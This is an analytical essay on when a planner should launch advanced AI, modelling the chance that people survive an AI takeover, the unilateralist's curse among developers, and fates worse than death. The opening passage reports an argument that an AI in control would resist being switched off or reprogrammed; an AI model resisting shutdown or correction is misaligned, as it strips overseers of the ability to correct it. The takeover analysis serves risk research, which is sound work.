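A planner who decides not to build the AI this year can still build it next year, but an AI takeover would probably be irreversible. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI in control would resist being switched off or reprogrammed, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. They add that its abilities would grow much faster than people's, so people's chance of regaining control would shrink each year.

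Waiting also causes permanent losses, because people die during the delay. Bostrom's timing model counts those deaths, so we can use it to compare the two mistakes. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A planner who believes the survival credit is 0.5 launches after 2.8 years, while one who believes it is zero waits 9.4 years. If the credit is actually zero, the first planner launches 6.6 years too early and the average person loses 88 years of life expectancy, while if it is actually 0.5, the second waits 6.6 years too long and the average person loses 52. (These figures extend Bostrom's model.) Overestimating the credit is still the worse mistake, but by much less than in the first example.

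A delay can also become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, people might put it off again, which Bostrom compares to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Even without such inconsistency, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group has a reason to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing.

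### How hopeful estimates come to prevail

Even if estimates of $s$ are right on average, the estimate that people act on may be too high. When several developers can each launch an AI, the most optimistic one launches first. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever several people can act alone and make different errors, even if none of them is reckless or means harm.

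Suppose the true $s$ is 0.5 and the takeover risk is 20 percent, so building yields 96 and is a mistake. Each developer's estimate of $s$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and a developer launches if its estimate is above 0.75. A single developer then launches by mistake 19 percent of the time. The chance that at least one launches is 65 percent with five developers and 87 percent with ten.

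This calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent and that no developer learns from the others' restraint. Real developers read many of the same arguments, which makes the problem smaller. It would also shrink if a developer took the others' restraint as evidence that its own estimate was too high. The curse follows logically from its assumptions, but that doesn't tell us how strongly it affects AI companies.

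The people who decide may also be unusually willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, and think these leaders' public appearances and careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". The evidence for this is indirect. Several company leaders have put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more and kept building AI. That could mean they tolerate a lot of risk, or that they believe a rival would build it anyway.

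Tolerance for risk is different from optimism about survival, but the two combine to raise the takeover risk a planner will accept. If half of people survive a takeover and live as they would have without AI, Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner accepts a takeover risk of 0.56 percent, while their more risk-tolerant planner, with logarithmic utility, accepts 62 percent. A decision-maker's risk tolerance is therefore at least as much a reason for concern as their estimate of $s$.

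Forecasters normally learn from their mistakes, but nobody can check an estimate of $s$ until an AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that forecasts on Metaculus probably lean towards optimism, because "points won't matter if everybody dies". Someone who predicts that AIs will spare people can get credit if they are right, but if everyone dies, nobody will be left to mark the prediction wrong. It is only a guess that the lack of feedback has made forecasters too hopeful, and a forecaster could also gain attention by being too gloomy.

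The evidence that experts can be biased in general is better. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), a paper on how to combine conflicting beliefs, cites experiments in which policy professionals held biased beliefs. It also cites a finding that professional investors often choose what to sell so badly that selling at random would have done better. Neither finding concerns AI or shows that experts would be too hopeful about it. Growiec and Prettner cite a more directly relevant study by Field (2025), which finds that experts disagree about p(doom) partly because some know the main arguments about AI safety much better than others. The study also identifies two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

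In *full speed ahead*, Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage motivated reasoning in Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he thinks is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. He points out that intelligence doesn't reliably protect against such reasoning. He gives no evidence that the paper has changed anyone's plans. Still, a survivor payoff would be convenient for anyone who already wanted to launch, since it can make a risk that looks unacceptable look acceptable.

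### When optimism reduces the chance of survival

A planner who expects people to survive a takeover has less reason to prevent one. In the example, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1.02 if $s$ is 0.1 but only 0.38 if $s$ is 0.9.

That would be reasonable if the estimate were right and $s$ were fixed. But some of the work that would make AIs less likely to take over might also make them kinder if they did. A planner who assumes they will be kind regardless may neglect that work.

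Suppose the takeover risk is 9 percent, the true $s$ is 0.1, and a research programme would raise $s$ to 0.6 but lower welfare by 2 units. The higher $s$ would add 0.09 × 0.5 × 80 = 3.6 units of expected welfare, for a net gain of 1.6. A planner who believes that $s$ is already 0.9 thinks the programme can raise it by at most 0.1, which would add only 0.7 units, so this planner skips the research and builds the AI anyway. The expected gain over the status quo is then 0.8 units instead of 2.4.

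This mechanism is only an argument so far, and it doesn't inevitably follow from believing that some people would survive. Greenblatt, whose estimate of $s$ is among the higher ones, writes in his notes for Redwood Research that a takeover with survivors would still disempower humanity and probably make the future much less good. Someone who agrees with him on both points has good reason to keep working on safety.

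### Lives worse than death

So far, the worst outcome considered has been death, with a payoff of zero. One reader of Bostrom's paper objects that AI could do much worse than kill everyone, for example by keeping large numbers of people in servitude they could never escape. The reader thinks such outcomes are typical of near misses, in which an AI's developers almost succeed in aligning it.

Adding them to the formula takes one more term. Let $q$ be the chance that a takeover leaves people in lives worse than death, and $W_N$ the (negative) payoff of those lives. The cutoff becomes

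$$p^* = \frac{W_A-W_0}{W_A-s\,W_S-q\,W_N}$$

where $s$ now covers only survival in lives worth living. With $s$ at 0.5, good survival contributes 40. A further 10 percent chance of a payoff of −400 contributes −40, which cancels the credit exactly and returns the cutoff to 9.1 percent. If the payoff is −800, the expected value of a takeover is −40 and the cutoff falls to 10/150, or 6.7 percent. A takeover is then worse in expectation than extinction, even though half of takeovers leave people with tolerable lives.

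| Chance of a life worse than death, $q$ | Cutoff, payoff −100 | Cutoff, payoff −400 | Cutoff, payoff −800 | Cutoff, payoff −4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 2.1% |

An AI that could extend good lives could also extend bad ones, so a payoff of −400 is possible. If 40 ordinary years are worth 100, each is worth 2.5, and a year as bad as an ordinary year is good is worth −2.5. The payoff is then −400 for 160 such bad years and −3,500 for 1,400 of them.

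The possibility of long, miserable lives especially weakens Bostrom's remark that a 100 percent risk of misalignment could be tolerable. His undiscounted test could be met if half of humanity survived, with a 3 percent chance that the AI shared its medicine. People would then get an average of 40.4 years, just above the 40 they have without AI. A chance of about 1 in 3,500 that the AI would keep everyone in misery for 1,400 years is enough to erase that gain. The 97 percent cutoff that applies when takeover means extinction changes much less. Even with a 10 percent chance of such misery after a takeover and a 50 percent chance of an ordinary life, a takeover risk of up to 89 percent would pass the test, because the gain from success is so large.

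In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt calls it "pretty unlikely, but not impossible" that an AI would actively want to kill people or do something as bad to them. He expects that on reflection most AIs would prefer something less tied to the people who happen to be alive. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, which he thinks would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

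If every case in Greenblatt's 8 percent estimate for this cause were a life worse than death, the payoff for such a life would have to be −500 to cancel the credit from a 50 percent chance of good survival. Most of the 8 percent is presumably ordinary killing, so $q$ should be lower and the payoff would have to be even more negative. But Greenblatt counts some fates worse than death as deaths, so his estimate of the share who die may already include outcomes that should score below zero.

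Other readers question whether anyone would want human servants when machines could do every job better. This answers the fear of forced labour well, but the reader they are answering worries mainly about powerful people who would enjoy dominating others. He expects them to align the AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever. Another reader imagines a luxurious utopia whose ruler has brainwashed everyone to feel grateful, and argues that this might still be better than a world with death and suffering.

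An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant isn't misaligned in the usual sense, so a model with two outcomes could count it as a success, and it would lower the aligned value instead of the value of a takeover. If 5 percent of successes had a payoff of −100, the aligned value would fall from 110 to 99.5, and the planner would refuse to build even if a misaligned takeover were impossible. Near misses can also come from a small error in what the AI values. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population with lives barely worth living, while one that maximised average welfare might restrict births or kill people.

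Leaving these outcomes out may make Bostrom's model simpler, but it also makes launching look better. One defence is that he omits them on purpose, as part of the "arcane" considerations he sets aside. But his examples of these include simulations, aliens and infinite ethics, and servitude under a cruel ruler doesn't seem to belong with them, since most people would understand it immediately.

Partial progress on safety could make lives worse than death more likely if near misses produce them. Suppose safety work raises the chance of good survival from 0.3 to 0.5 but also creates a 3 percent chance of a life worse than death. The first effect adds 16 to the value of a takeover. The second subtracts 12 if the bad payoff is −400 and 24 if it is −800, so the work helps in the first case and hurts in the second. No evidence from an actual takeover shows which is more likely, and a planner who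 excludes negative payoffs would overlook the possible harm.

### The cost of scoring survivors at zero

Zero is still the wrong score for a takeover when survivors would have lives worth living. If $s$ is 0.5 and the takeover risk is 12 percent, building yields 101.6, which is 1.6 more than not building. A planner who scores every takeover at zero would mistakenly refuse to build, because the risk exceeds the zero-payoff cutoff of 9.1 percent.

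Scoring survival after a takeover at zero can also lead the planner to choose a more dangerous AI. For example, one AI might have a 5 percent risk of a takeover that kills everyone, and another an 8 percent risk of a takeover that spares everyone nine times out of ten. Counting survivors, the first yields 104.5 and the second 107. A planner who scores survivors at zero rates the second at only 101.2 and picks the first, which raises the chance of extinction from 0.8 to 5 percent.

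A planner who assigns zero value to surviving a takeover may also wait too long to launch. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 400 million people would die during an unnecessary delay of 6.6 years. Bostrom adds that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should usually launch earlier than his basic models suggest.

Efforts to delay AI can also backfire in ways the models leave out. Bostrom lists more than a dozen. For example, a pause could drive the work into secret military programmes, or hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. If people call for a pause too early and nothing bad happens, they may find it harder to get one later, when it would help.

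Giving every cautious party a veto would create the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because one party's error could block a worthwhile launch. At a 12 percent risk with a true $s$ of 0.5, building is worthwhile, but any developer who estimates $s$ at less than a third would object. If five developers make the same kinds of errors as before and each has a veto, at least one blocks the launch 82 percent of the time.

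### Choosing when nobody knows s

According to *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, researchers have generally assumed that a planner knows enough to work out the best action, although the consequences of decisions are often highly uncertain. Using a single value of $s$ in the formula makes the same assumption. The table compares some alternatives for a planner who thinks $s$ could be 0.1 or 0.9.

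| Rule | Highest takeover risk accepted | Largest loss if $s$ is really 0.1 | Largest gain forgone if $s$ is really 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the hopeful estimate | 26.3% | 16.8 | 0 |
| Use the mean, 0.5 | 14.3% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Never count $s$ above 0.25 | 11.1% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Use the worst case, 0.1 | 9.8% | 0 | 6.3 |
| Score every takeover at zero | 9.1% | 0.7* | 6.5 |

*This rule is too cautious even when $s$ is 0.1, so the loss is a forgone gain.

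The mean gives the highest expected welfare if the two values are equally likely. It also minimises the larger of the two possible losses, so a planner who wanted to minimise the worst regret would choose the same cutoff without knowing the probabilities. But the mean of people's estimates will be too high if hopeful people are more likely to be the ones deciding, or if the estimates leave out fates worse than death.

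A worst-case rule protects against overestimating the chance of being spared, but its result depends entirely on which cases the planner considers. If they include a takeover that is certain to give everyone a payoff of −800, the cutoff falls to 1.1 percent. If there is no limit to how bad survival could be, the planner can accept no risk. The rule also gives a terrible outcome with a one-in-a-million chance the same influence as a likely one. The Hurwicz rule softens this by taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With 80 percent of the weight on the worst case, the cutoff is 11.2 percent, but the choice of weight is subjective.

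A cap on the survival credit gives nearly the same result and is easier to enforce. If developers may never count $s$ above 0.25, none of them will accept a takeover risk above 11.1 percent, however hopeful they are. In the earlier example with a 20 percent risk, all five developers would refuse, so the unilateralist's curse would do no harm. The cap should still allow negative payoffs. Its level is arbitrary, and a planner with unusually good evidence that people would survive would have to ignore some of it. These drawbacks seem acceptable while the evidence is as weak as it is now.

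Economists have also studied how to choose when experts disagree. Mudekereza describes an earlier proposal by Brunnermeier and colleagues, under which a planner prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every plausible belief. In the example, this planner builds if the risk is below 9.8 percent and refuses if it is above 26.3 percent. Between those levels, the planner cannot rank the two options because the better one depends on $s$, about which the experts disagree.

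Mudekereza's own planner always reaches an answer, and worries that every expert's model may be wrong. The planner imagines an adversary who replaces an expert's probabilities with worse ones but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between the two sets. The lower the penalty, the more cautious the planner becomes. Mudekereza proves that under certain conditions the planner adopts a single person's belief instead of averaging the experts' beliefs, partly because it regards an average of two models as a statistical artefact that is less well supported than either original.

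The proof lets the planner choose the belief that makes the best available policy look best, and applied to survivors, that favours the hopeful expert. With a moderate penalty (50 on the example's scale), a planner who adopts the belief that $s$ is 0.9 accepts a takeover risk of up to 14.4 percent. One who adopts 0.1 accepts only 3 percent. The adversary makes both planners more cautious than the simple formula does, but at a 12 percent risk this method of choosing a belief would still lead to a launch. (Mudekereza doesn't consider survivors, and these figures are an application of the paper's criterion.)

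*Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, a 2026 revision of the paper, keeps the result and adds that averaging becomes possible if people have different tastes and share some beliefs. Shared beliefs could be hard to find here. If one expert finds values of $s$ from 0 to 0.15 plausible and another finds values from 0.4 to 0.6 plausible, they have no belief about $s$ in common.

Instead of choosing between the experts, a planner could wait for better evidence. At a takeover risk of 12 percent, with equal chances that $s$ is 0.1 or 0.9, building now yields 101.6, and waiting for research that reveals $s$ yields 102.7 on average. Research that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time would yield just under 102. Research that was right less than about 71 percent of the time would not help, because the planner would build regardless of the result. The risk that a delay becomes permanent reduces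 these gains. Waiting for perfect research is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent ban is below 41 percent, and for research that is right 80 percent of the time, the chance must be below 18 percent. Losses from the delay itself lower both limits further.

Bostrom models something similar for the risk of catastrophe. His planner starts with seven possible values for the risk, from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Testing raises expected welfare, but the tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If the risk stayed fixed, ten passes in a row would shift the odds between those two only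 from even to about three to one in favor of the lower risk.

Tests of $s$ would be even weaker, because researchers can't safely put an AI in control to see how it treats people. As Bostrom notes, even good tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer who would launch regardless of the results gains nothing by waiting for them.
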